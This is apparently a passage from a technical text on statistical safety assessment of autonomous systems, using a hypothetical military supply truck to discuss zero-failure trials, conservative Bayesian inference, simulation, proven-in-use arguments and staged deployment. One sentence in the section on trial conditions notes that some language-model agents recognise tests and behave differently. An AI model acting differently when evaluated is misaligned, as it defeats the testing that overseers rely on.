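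Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time for their target falls to 1.3 years. They warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that someone must judge whether each output was correct. The truck's braking monitor is easier to test because it acts only on demand and has a modest target of one failure per 1,000 demands.

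### Accuracy is not a failure rate

Engineers sometimes compare a classifier's error rate directly with a system's failure rate, although the first is measured per decision and the second per hour. In their slides on the Dstl study, McCloskey and colleagues compare a classifier's 99% accuracy with the 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour expected of high-integrity systems. They conclude that the classifier fails at least 1,000 times too often, which is the ratio of 1% to 10⁻⁵. That ratio is right only if the classifier makes one decision an hour and every error is dangerous.

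Engineers convert the probability of error per decision into an hourly error rate by multiplying it by the number of decisions per hour. If the truck's detector examines ten pictures a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 99% accuracy 360 of them are errors. That is 36 million times the truck's target, but few of those errors could hurt anyone, so this comparison is misleading too. Many are false alarms on an empty track, and in others the detector misses a person in one picture but finds them a tenth of a second later.

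Encounters with people are a more useful unit. If the fleet of fifty trucks has 20 encounters a day, each truck has one about every 14 hours, so its target allows one harmful collision per 7,300 encounters. As with recall, the collision rate depends on whether the detector's errors are spread across many people or concentrated on a few. If the detector misses 1% of people in every picture taken of them, it misses one person in every 100 encounters. This would cause 73 times the allowed number of collisions, unless the braking monitor or the person prevented most of them.

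Accuracy also depends on how common each kind of input is. McCloskey and colleagues give the example of an access control system for 1,000 people, of whom ten may enter. A system that refuses everyone is right in 990 cases, an accuracy of 99% (the slides mistakenly give 99.9%), although it wrongly refuses all ten people who may enter. Similarly, a detector that never reports anyone is 99.9% accurate if only one in 1,000 of the truck's pictures contains a person. Assessors should therefore measure missed people and false alarms separately.

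### Conditions for a valid trial

The zero-failure rule counts every hour as new evidence, but hours are not always independent. The trucks all run the same software, so a condition that causes one to fail may cause them all to fail. Koopman, Kane and Black give examples of events that could affect a whole fleet at once, such as a blizzard, a leap second or pedestrians in Halloween costumes. Suppose the truck is dangerous only in a kind of winter that comes one year in ten. A trial of seven winters has a 48% chance of missing it. With fifty trucks, the assessors could complete the 300,000 hours in three years, but the chance of missing such a winter would rise to 73%.

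The trial also has to resemble the conditions of service. As Littlewood points out, reliability depends on the environment as well as the product. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. If the truck drives 300,000 hours on depot roads, the result supports a claim only about depot roads. Assessors can make the trial more representative by choosing routes, loads and times of day at random from the army's supply plans, though those plans may change in a war.

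The truck must stay the same throughout the trial. Retraining the detector normally restarts the count, although *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a way to keep using earlier driving as partial evidence when the operating conditions change.

Observers also have to notice the failures. If they record only half of the harmful collisions, the truck needs 600,000 hours without a recorded one. Soldiers will report most injuries, but a detector's errors are easy to overlook unless people check its pictures.

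Finally, the truck and the people around it must behave during the trial as they will in service. Soldiers may keep further away from a truck they know is being tested. Some language-model agents can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so their test results may not represent their behaviour in service.

### Random components

None of these conditions requires the truck's parts to be deterministic. As Littlewood explains, even a program that always fails on the same input needs a probabilistic claim, because nobody knows when that input will next occur. The truck's planner adds a second source of chance, its random seed. If *s* is a scene and P(*s*) is how often it occurs, the overall probability of failure is

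P(failure) = Σₛ P(*s*) P(failure | *s*).

For a fully deterministic truck in a completely specified scene, P(failure | *s*) is either 0 or 1, but with a random planner it can be anything in between. The trial measures the average in both cases, so the zero-failure rule still works, and the planner's randomness doesn't increase the 300,000 hours needed.

Randomness does increase the number of runs needed to assess how the truck handles one particular scene, because a pass with one seed is evidence only about that seed. Assessors need 299 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the truck fails in fewer than 1% of runs of that scene.

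Repeating scenes is a poor way to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose assessors can run 3,000 simulated encounters. If they draw 3,000 scenes at random, run each once with a new seed and see no failures, they can claim fewer than one failure per 1,000 encounters. If they instead run 300 scenes ten times each, also without failures, they may only be able to claim fewer than one per 100, because a failure that depends entirely on the scene had just 300 chances to appear.

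### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 95% confidence from a zero-failure trial means that a truck that misses its target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the truck meets its target. Bayesian inference gives that probability, but assessors must first specify a prior distribution, which states how likely they thought each possible failure rate was before the trial. When a trial produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one.

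Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which lets assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some low value, instead of a full prior distribution. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the trial, and assessors report that figure.

Let *θ* be the assessors' prior confidence that the truck's rate is at most *ε*, a level safer than the target *r*. If the truck then drives *t* hours without a collision, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε* and the rest on a rate just above *r*. The reported confidence is

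*C* = *θe*⁻ᵋᵗ / (*θe*⁻ᵋᵗ + (1 − *θ*)*e*⁻ʳᵗ).

Suppose *ε* is one harmful collision per million hours, a tenth of the truck's target rate. Assessors who begin 90% confident that the truck is this safe need about 83,000 hours without a collision to reach 95% confidence that it meets the target, and those who begin 50% confident need about 327,000. Assessors who begin only 10% confident can claim only 62% confidence in the target after 300,000 hours without a collision.

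Most of the reduction in trial length therefore comes from the evidence for *θ*. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* partly on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, had no safety faults. They also mention simulation and the verification of simple safety subsystems. The truck's braking monitor has many predecessors, but the detector has few with a known long-term record. Assessors can justify the shorter trial only if they can defend 90% for the whole truck.

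One collision can cancel this reduction in test hours. The calculation then also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, since no truck has a failure rate of zero. Suppose assessors set the limit at one collision per 10 million hours, and the first collision comes just after they reach 95% confidence at 83,000 hours. Their confidence falls to 17%, and they need about 540,000 hours in total, with no further collisions, to return to 95%. The ordinary calculation requires less after one collision, at 474,000 hours.

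Popov considers the method too brittle for this reason. In an example with five vehicles that had driven a combined 500 miles, two accidents made the method's predictions so pessimistic that he thought them useless. Without accidents, its predictions were slightly more optimistic than those of a model with a separate accident rate for each operating condition. The second result is more worrying because assessors choose a conservative method to avoid optimism.

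Defenders of the method accept that its guarantee is limited. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe its conservatism as relative. The worst prior depends on the evidence, the statistical model and the claim, so a prior that is conservative for a claim about the failure rate may not be conservative for a claim about the next 1,000 demands. An assessor with the same beliefs, data and model cannot reach a more pessimistic figure than the one reported, but an assessor with a more realistic model or more detailed data may.

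### What coarse records can hide

A truck's log may record that the braking monitor failed but not whether it missed a person or braked unnecessarily. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined how much this missing detail matters. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which classifies each situation as safe or unsafe. Before the trial, the assessors are 90% confident that the monitor makes fewer than about 1.1 errors per 10 billion classifications, and after it they want 95% confidence in a less strict limit.

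If the monitor makes no errors, ignoring the types of error makes no difference. But if it makes one error after about 900 billion correct classifications, assessors who know the type of error, and who believe that each type has a small minimum probability, need about 10¹³ further correct classifications to recover their confidence. This is about 1,000 times as many as they would need if they ignored the types. At ten classifications a second, 10¹³ would take one vehicle about 32,000 years.

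The result is still more extreme if the assessors have set a minimum only for the total error rate. In the worst case, a good monitor never makes the type of error that occurred, so a single such error implies that the monitor is not good. No number of later successes then restores the assessors' confidence. Assessors with the coarse log would miss this possibility and report that a modest amount of further testing was enough, even with a conservative method.

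Salako and Muhammad also suggest that, when logs are already incomplete, assessors repeat the calculation for every possible combination of error types and report the lowest confidence. For the truck, recording the type of each error from the start would be better, but this can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct, usually in a simulator, what would have happened if the truck had kept going, and the answer depends on how well the simulator predicts people's movements.

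The method is also sensitive to the assumption that trials are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, the assessors' worst-case confidence rose at first as the monitor kept running without errors, but eventually fell to zero. A very long run of successes can come from a reliable monitor or from an unreliable one that has met only easy conditions. Their figures are illustrative and apply to single classifications, and they do not convert the figures into accidents per hour.

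### Ways to need fewer hours

The simplest way to shorten a trial is to leave out the driving in which nobody could be hurt. The truck's target allows one harmful collision per 7,300 encounters, so assessors need about 22,000 encounters without one. The fleet of 50 would take three years to reach that number in normal service, but a test track staging 100 encounters a day would take about seven months. This works only if the staged encounters are the right mixture, including those in which a truck surprises someone. Volunteers can't safely take part in the most dangerous ones.

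Dividing the operating domain into regions can help for a similar reason. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, two of whom work at Dstl, apply this idea to learned classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate two quantities for each: the probability *qᵢ* that the next input falls in region *i*, and the probability *λᵢ* that the classifier gets an input from that region wrong. The overall probability of misclassification is then

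*λ* = Σᵢ *qᵢλᵢ*.

To estimate *λᵢ*, they generate small variations of a labelled picture and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They can reuse the label because, in the image data sets that earlier researchers examined, pictures of different things differed from each other much more than these variations differ from the original. Checking against the correct label matters because a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly consistent but useless.

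This gives assessors more information from each labelled picture. But *qᵢ* comes from a sample of past inputs, so the estimate is only as representative as that sample. Testing small variations of a picture of a standing soldier also provides little evidence about pictures of a soldier under a camouflage net, which need a separate region.

Dividing a trial into larger regions, such as clear weather and smoke, lets assessors recalculate the risk when the mixture of conditions changes, for example when an enemy starts to use more smoke. Without other evidence, it does not reduce the 300,000 hours needed for a collision-free trial, because each region needs its share of the driving. Popov found that a model with separate regions can predict a higher accident risk after a period with no accidents, if vehicles have started to spend more time in poorly tested conditions. A single overall estimate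 of the accident rate would have fallen over the same period. *CUBICS* (2026) likewise gives a learned component a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one global probability.

Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent in a simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a soldier steps out from behind a parked vehicle in one of every 10,000 encounters. Assessors simulate 10,000 encounters, include this event in half of them and see 50 collisions, all involving it. The event was 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in service, so each collision counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. The estimated rate is 50/5,000 collisions per 10,000 encounters, or one per million. With an ordinary sample of 10,000 encounters, the assessors would probably have seen no collisions.

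The correction is only as accurate as the frequency it uses. If soldiers actually step out in one of every 1,000 encounters, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Assessors also cannot increase the frequency of an event they haven't thought of.

Extreme value theory uses near misses to estimate the rate of collisions. Assessors measure how close the truck comes to a person in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend it to a distance of zero. For distances below a threshold, the usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution,

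P(*Z* > *z*) = (1 + *ξz*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *Z* is how far the distance falls below the threshold, *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *e*^(−*z*/*σ*).

Suppose the truck passes within a metre of someone in 2% of encounters, and *σ* is 0.2 metres. With *ξ* = 0, the curve predicts one collision per 7,400 encounters, which just meets the target. With *ξ* = −0.1 it predicts one per 51,000, and with *ξ* = 0.1 it predicts one per 2,900, which misses it. Assessors would need a large number of near misses to distinguish these three values, so their data may not show whether the truck meets its target.

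The method also assumes that collisions are near misses that went slightly further. This is reasonable if the truck detects people but sometimes brakes late. But if the detector misses someone entirely, the truck may hit them at full speed without any earlier near misses of that kind. Koopman, Kane and Black raise a similar objection to predicting fatal crashes from minor ones, because autonomous vehicles may not have the same mix of accidents as human drivers.

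Redundant parts can also reduce the testing each part needs, but only to the extent that they fail independently.

### Simulation and its transfer to the field

Assessors can run thousands of virtual trucks at once in a simulator and drive them at people without hurting anyone. Running at real-time speed, 1,000 copies would complete the 300,000 hours in less than two weeks. But the zero-failure rule would then support a claim about the simulated truck, and assessors would need further evidence that the claim holds for the real one.

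Part of that evidence concerns the choice of scenes. Koopman, Kane and Black note that simulation can reduce field testing for rare events but does not show which rare events matter. To discover those events, developers still need to observe the roads for as long as before, though they can do much of this from ordinary vehicles with human drivers. For the truck, they could put cameras on the army's existing supply trucks. If developers fix the truck until it passes every simulated scene, they then need to test it on new scenes, because faults that the old scenes do not trigger could remain.

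Some regulators rely on a fixed set of scenarios. Popov expects certification in the European Union to use scenarios provided by the regulator, which developers may run on roads, test tracks or simulators. He argues that this approach assumes without justification that a vehicle that passes difficult scenarios will also be safe in easy ones. He also finds it unclear what claim a pass supports and with how much confidence. If a vehicle passes 100 scenarios drawn at random from those it will meet in use, assessors can be 95% confident only that it will fail in fewer than 3% of the scenarios it meets. This calculation does not apply if experts chose the test scenarios for their difficulty.

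The rest of the evidence concerns the simulator's accuracy, and the most dangerous errors are collisions it fails to reproduce. Assessors can look for these by staging failures on a test track with dummies and replaying each one in the simulator. If the simulator reproduces all of 59 randomly chosen failures, they can be 95% confident that it reproduces at least 95% of failures of those kinds. They can then simulate slightly more hours to allow for the up to 5% it may miss.

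No number of simulated hours can make up for a kind of failure that the simulator never produces. The real collision rate has two parts:

*r* = *r*(failures the simulator can reproduce) + *r*(failures it cannot).

Simulation can show that the risk from failures it models is small, but it gives no information about the risk from other failures. If the simulator doesn't model dust on the camera lens, the virtual truck will never hit anyone because of it. Once assessors have thought of dust, they can add it to the simulator or test dusty lenses in a workshop. They still need field trials to put an upper limit on the rate of failures that nobody has thought of. Showing from trials alone that those failures cause fewer than one harmful collision per 100,000 hours takes the same 300,000 hours.

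## Arguments from past safe operation

Developers often use evidence from past service to argue that a system, or one of its parts, will be safe because it has been safe so far. Assessors cannot complete 300,000 hours of trials before delivery, but fifty trucks in ordinary service will accumulate that many hours in three years. Those hours cost the assessors very little, and they come from real supply runs, so nobody has to show that the conditions were realistic.

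Engineers call an argument from past safe operation a "proven in use" argument. According to Koopman, Kane and Black in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, such arguments were traditionally used to bring existing components under new safety standards.

### Conditions for the argument

Suppose the truck's developers buy its range sensor from a maker of mining vehicles, and the sensor's software has run for 100 million hours in mines without a dangerous failure. By the zero-failure rule, assessors could be 95% confident that it has fewer than three dangerous failures per 100 million hours on average. For this rate to apply to the truck, the software must be the same, the truck must use it in the same way, the hours must be sufficient for the claim, and the mine operators must have recorded every failure.

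Developers often check only one condition, the number of hours. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client with a similar total and warn that simply putting such numbers into the formula generally doesn't work, because the other conditions do not hold.

The condition about use is especially strict. Ladkin and Littlewood require each input to be exactly as frequent in the new use as in the old one. For example, a particular combination of inputs may switch some software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the mines but sometimes occurs on the truck, the sensor will sometimes fail, even if all its other inputs are unchanged.

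Software can also depend on its surroundings in ways its developers don't know about. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. An enemy could quickly discover such a dependence, even if years of records from places without jammers showed no sign of it.

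Ladkin and Littlewood also limit the calculation to deterministic software that, in effect, starts each run from the same state. The calculation can still cover the truck's random planner if assessors treat its seed as an input. A component that keeps memory between runs is harder to assess, because its later runs do not start under the same conditions as its first.

Accurate records are hard to keep because people tend not to report failures that do no harm. If the truck's detector misses a soldier and the braking monitor stops the truck, the log may show only another hour without a collision. After a few years, someone may propose removing the monitor to save money, although the monitor may be the reason for the good record. Koopman, Kane and Black connect this kind of mistake with the accidents involving the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. They also warn that if investigators always blame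 something else for an accident, an unsafe component can keep a clean record indefinitely.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers kept this function running into the flight so they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

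Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number related to this speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the software's 16-bit integer could hold. The error shut down the backup unit and then, within a fraction of a second, the active unit, which ran the same software. The main computer treated a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

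Ariane 4 had a good record, but more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because that rocket never produced a number large enough to trigger it. Engineers had examined this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements, so nobody tested the system against it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the failure.

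The truck's developers could follow this advice by listing the differences between a mine and a supply route, such as rain, vibration and speed, and testing how each one affects the sensor. This would take much less than 100 million hours, but it would cover only the differences they recognised.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, explained in a speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013), that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

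The RAF Nimrod had a safety case that took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000. The Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that the safety case missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

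Those 30 years did not meet the conditions for a proven-in-use argument. The design had changed, and flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the accident, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings. The aircraft's use had changed too. In Judiciary UK's transcript, *"PIPER 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave describes heavier flying over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and growing maintenance problems as the aircraft aged.

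The assumption also did harm by discouraging the search for hazards. A careful analysis could have found the hot pipe regardless of the aircraft's safety record. Several years of safe operation by a fleet of autonomous trucks could likewise discourage its assessors from looking for hazards.

### How much future a clean record supports

Even when a record meets every condition, it supports surprisingly little by itself. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered assessors who begin with no idea of a system's failure rate. One way to represent this ignorance is to treat all failure rates *λ* as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of *s* more is then

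∫*e*^(−*λ*(*t*+*s*)) d*λ* / ∫*e*^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. If the fleet of fifty trucks drives for a year without a harmful collision, these assessors can expect only an even chance of a second such year. After three such years, the chance of a fourth is 75%. They would need 19 such years to expect a 95% chance of a twentieth.

Three collision-free years are still enough to support the truck's top claim with 95% confidence. This is compatible with the 75% figure because the top claim allows some collisions. A fleet that barely met its target would have only a 37% chance of a collision-free year.

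### Software that may have no faults

Assessors usually know something about a system before it enters service. They may have good reason to think that a simple program has no faults, meaning mistakes that could make it violate a safety requirement in its intended use. A program without faults will never fail in this way.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine this belief with a record of operation. Let *p* be the assessors' prior probability that the program has no faults. If it does have faults, let *q* be its probability of failure per demand. After *r* demands without a failure, the probability of *n* more is

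[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*r*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*r*].

The assessors don't know *q*, so they use the value that gives the lowest probability of surviving the next *n* demands, which is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. If *q* were large, the program would almost certainly have failed already, and if *q* were tiny, it would probably not fail in the next *n* demands either. The worst value lies between these extremes. When *p* is 0.9 and *n* equals *r*, a fault with this value of *q* would have had about an even chance of causing a failure already.

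The table gives the resulting lower limits.

| Prior probability of no faults | Chance of as many failure-free demands again | Chance of ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The chance never falls below *p*, even for an unlimited future. The last row shows zero because a clean record guarantees nothing without some probability of fault-freeness or another belief about the failure rate. The program might still run without failing. Littlewood and Strigini's even chance is higher because their assessors assumed a particular spread of failure rates, whereas this method allows any spread.

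An assumption that looks cautious can raise the calculated chance of future success well above the worst case. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the assessors treat every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely if the program has faults. This seems pessimistic because a faulty program would then fail on half of its demands on average, but 100 successes almost rule out such a bad program. The assessors would therefore calculate a 99.5% chance of 100 more successes, compared with 83% in the worst case.

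The possibility that software is fault-free also helps when demands may not be independent. For the self-driving car's monitor, a long run of successes eventually destroyed the assessors' confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this cannot happen if the software may be fault-free. Its example is a nuclear protection system simple enough that it could plausibly have no faults.

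To support a value for *p*, developers might point to earlier products from the same process that never showed a fault, or to evidence that their checks catch nearly all faults. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that more rigorous development standards should increase confidence that software has no faults, rather than support a particular failure rate. They propose checking this by counting how many systems developed to a given standard have ever failed. However, a past product with no known faults may still have unknown ones.

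A value of *p* also applies only to a particular range of demands. The Ariane software could have been fault-free for Ariane 4's trajectory and still have had a fatal fault for Ariane 5's.

One failure destroys the argument, because a program that has failed is not fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers who see a supposedly faultless product fail normally withdraw it and investigate. Confidence can recover with further successes if the assessors stated more detailed beliefs at the start. In one set of examples from Salako and Muhammad, the assessors assign probabilities to several ranges of failure probability as well as to fault-freeness.

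### Components known to make errors

The truck's braking monitor is a short program, so its developers might defend a fairly high probability that it has no faults. But they have already seen the person detector miss people in tests, so *p* is zero for any claim that it makes no errors. The detector's errors might never combine to cause a collision, but nobody could justify a high probability of that for the whole truck.

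*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes that assessors of complex systems start with a probability that the failure rate is very low, rather than zero. Suppose they are 90% confident that the truck causes at most one harmful collision per million hours. If it then operates for 100,000 hours in a year without a harmful collision, the chance of another such year is at least 88%. It would be at least 97% if they had started out 90% confident that the truck could never cause a harmful collision.

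This method also caps the worst-case chance of a clean year at 90.5%, even after a century of clean years, because the assessors have allowed for one collision per million hours. To raise that cap, they need other evidence for a lower collision rate, such as more simulation or a proof of some safety property.

The remaining doubt matters more than the low rate itself. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which assessors are 90% sure that a system's probability of an accident per mission is 10⁻⁷, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 10⁻². The overall probability is then

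0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

which is 10,000 times the rate that they believe is probably right. A record of safe missions reduces this figure by making the bad possibility less likely. After 1,000 safe missions, it would be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the failure probability in the bad case. Assessors can also look for a backup claim. If they can show that the probability is no worse than 10⁻⁴ even when their main argument is wrong, the overall figure falls to about 10⁻⁵ before the first mission.

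It is hard to justify 90% confidence in such a low rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes finding strong enough prior evidence for autonomous vehicles as an unsolved problem. Expensive assessments of conventional systems can be badly wrong too. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

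### Staged deployment

A record of safe operation is better evidence that a system will be safe for a limited period than that it will be safe for its whole life. Developers can therefore start with a few vehicles and use each period of safe operation to justify adding more. Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly a fleet can grow this way without exceeding a chosen level of risk.

Suppose the truck's assessors are 80% confident that it has at most one harmful collision per million hours, and the army will accept a 10% chance of a harmful collision in each new stage. Over a few thousand hours, that rate adds less than 1% to the risk, so the assessors can use the fault-free formula with *p* = 0.8 as an approximation. Under that formula, each period without a harmful collision supports another three times as long, measured in truck-months (one truck operating for one month).

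| Month | Clean truck-months so far | Trucks the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, on prior confidence alone |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 |

Almost the whole fleet could be in service by the fourth month, after only about 2,700 hours of driving. Most of the support for this deployment comes from the assessors' initial 80% confidence rather than the driving record. If they could defend only 50% confidence, the risk of a harmful collision in the fourth month might be as high as 30%.

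The safety claim has the least support in the first month, when there is no operating record. The assessors can guarantee only that the first truck has at least an 80% chance of not injuring anyone. The true chance may be much better, but the soldiers near that truck are exposed to the risk before anyone has field evidence about it. The army could protect them by keeping the truck slow and away from people, but those hours would provide little evidence about normal service. It could relax the restrictions gradually, but the early record would become less relevant at each step.

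The fleet's growth also affects how long a given amount of evidence lasts. Let *k* be the amount of future operation that each unit of clean operation supports. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports *k* more years. If new vehicles arrive at a constant rate, total operation increases with the square of time, so the supported period after *t* years is

(√(*k* + 1) − 1)*t*.

With *k* = 5, a year of safe operation supports about 17 more months instead of five years. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month. The supported period then drops to 10 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the supported period never falls below about 15 months. Developers who track this period can slow production before their evidence no longer supports continued operation.

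Rushby and colleagues think that staged deployment may explain how commercial aviation already works. An airliner type may make hundreds of millions of flights, but it has perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification. These tests can't support a prediction about the type's whole life, but they may support one about the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then support one about the next six. The explanation depends on a high probability that the software has no faults, which the truck's detector doesn't have.

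Koopman and Wagner propose a less mathematical version in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Developers would release a self-driving car after a practical amount of testing, backed by sound engineering and a strong safety culture, and would commit to acting on feedback from the road. They could deploy with less initial confidence if they monitored the cars more strictly. This is reasonable only if the monitoring reveals problems before they injure people and the developers are willing to stop the deployment when problems appear.

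A serious accident at an early stage should stop the expansion. Later, even an acceptably safe system will have accidents. The truck's target allows a fleet of fifty about one harmful collision a year, so an argument that fails after one collision can't support the fleet for its whole life. Bishop and colleagues recommend their method for the early period of such systems, and for a system's whole life only if its surroundings are simple and controlled. Once there have been enough accidents, assessors can estimate the accident rate directly, but for the truck this would mean waiting for several people to be hurt.

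### Updates, retraining and new theatres

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same. An update to the software can change it, and Koopman, Kane and Black reject the idea that a "small" update needs no new evidence, since one wrong character in the code can cause an accident. Engineers may be able to trace the effects of a changed line in the braking monitor and show that it can't delay the brakes. Retraining the detector may alter all of its parameters, so its developers can't confine the change to one part.

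If developers can show that an update made the system no less safe, they can count the old version's driving hours as the new version's. Bishop and colleagues note that any error would then understate the new version's safety. But they warn that attempts to repair a learned system may make its failure rate go up and down without steady improvement. A retrained detector that finds more people overall may still miss some whom the old one found.

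Retraining a learned component can make past safe operation weaker evidence for the parts that nobody changed. Zhao and colleagues point out that a new version of the learned component changes the failures that the safety subsystem must handle. Suppose the old detector mostly missed standing soldiers, whom the range sensor reported, and the new one mostly misses soldiers lying in ruts, whom the sensor can't detect either. The braking monitor is unchanged, but it will prevent fewer of the detector's errors from causing collisions.

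Moving the truck to a new theatre raises a similar problem, but discarding the old record completely would waste evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, August 2026) calculates how much of that record assessors can keep. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has driven safely in a city during winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessors want to claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. They start 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

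With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessors' confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because the assessors' starting beliefs limit how confident they can become.

This exchange rate applies to a favourable case, in which an unchanged vehicle moved to an easier season and adverse scenarios fell from 14% to 9% of the total. That drop is a reason to think summer is no worse, but the 90% figure is still a judgement. If the army moves its truck from woodland to a dusty valley, the assessors may have no reason to think the valley is as safe. They also cannot apply the rate to a retrained detector, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

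Good records make it easier to keep the evidence that remains relevant. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores each decision with the software version and the operating conditions, such as dry daytime driving within a certain range of speeds. The truck's assessors could use such a log to pick out the hours in dust and give them more weight when the truck moves to the valley.

### Learning in service

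A truck that learned while driving would soon differ from the one that assessors certified. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) concludes that most continuously learning systems will need continuous certification.

The truck could even learn dangerous behavior from operating safely. If soldiers always step aside when it approaches, it could learn to brake later to complete its deliveries faster. Its record would stay clean while its safety margin shrank, until it hit a soldier who didn't hear it coming. Until then, the assessors would have grown more confident, because their calculation assumed a constant failure rate.

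The fleet can still provide training data if the trucks themselves do not change. Developers can train a separate copy of the detector on the recordings, freeze it, test it and release it as a new version. They can then assess a fixed system, starting again with a few trucks.

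## Arguments from formal proof

A formal proof can cover every situation in a stated class, whereas trials and service records cover only situations the system has already met. In formal verification, engineers produce such a proof by describing the system and the required property mathematically, then showing by logic that the system has the property.

### What a proof establishes

John Rushby explains on a page at the research institute SRI that formal verification shows only that one formal model is consistent with another. The lower model usually describes the implementation, such as the braking monitor's program. The upper one describes the specification, such as "brake whenever an object is inside the stopping distance". A safety case can use the proof as one item of evidence, but its other parts still have to support five claims:

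- The lower model matches the real machine.
- The upper model captures what safety requires.
- The developers deliver the version that they verified.
- The tools that produced or checked the proof do not accept false statements.
- The assumptions of the proof hold in service.

Even careful work can leave the claim about the real machine unsupported. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about whether a neural network keeps a small drone stable. To make the problem easier for the tools, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them. The winning tool proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12, but all 80 results concern the approximation. To apply them to the real drone, somebody would still have to show that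 it moves in nearly the same way as the approximation.

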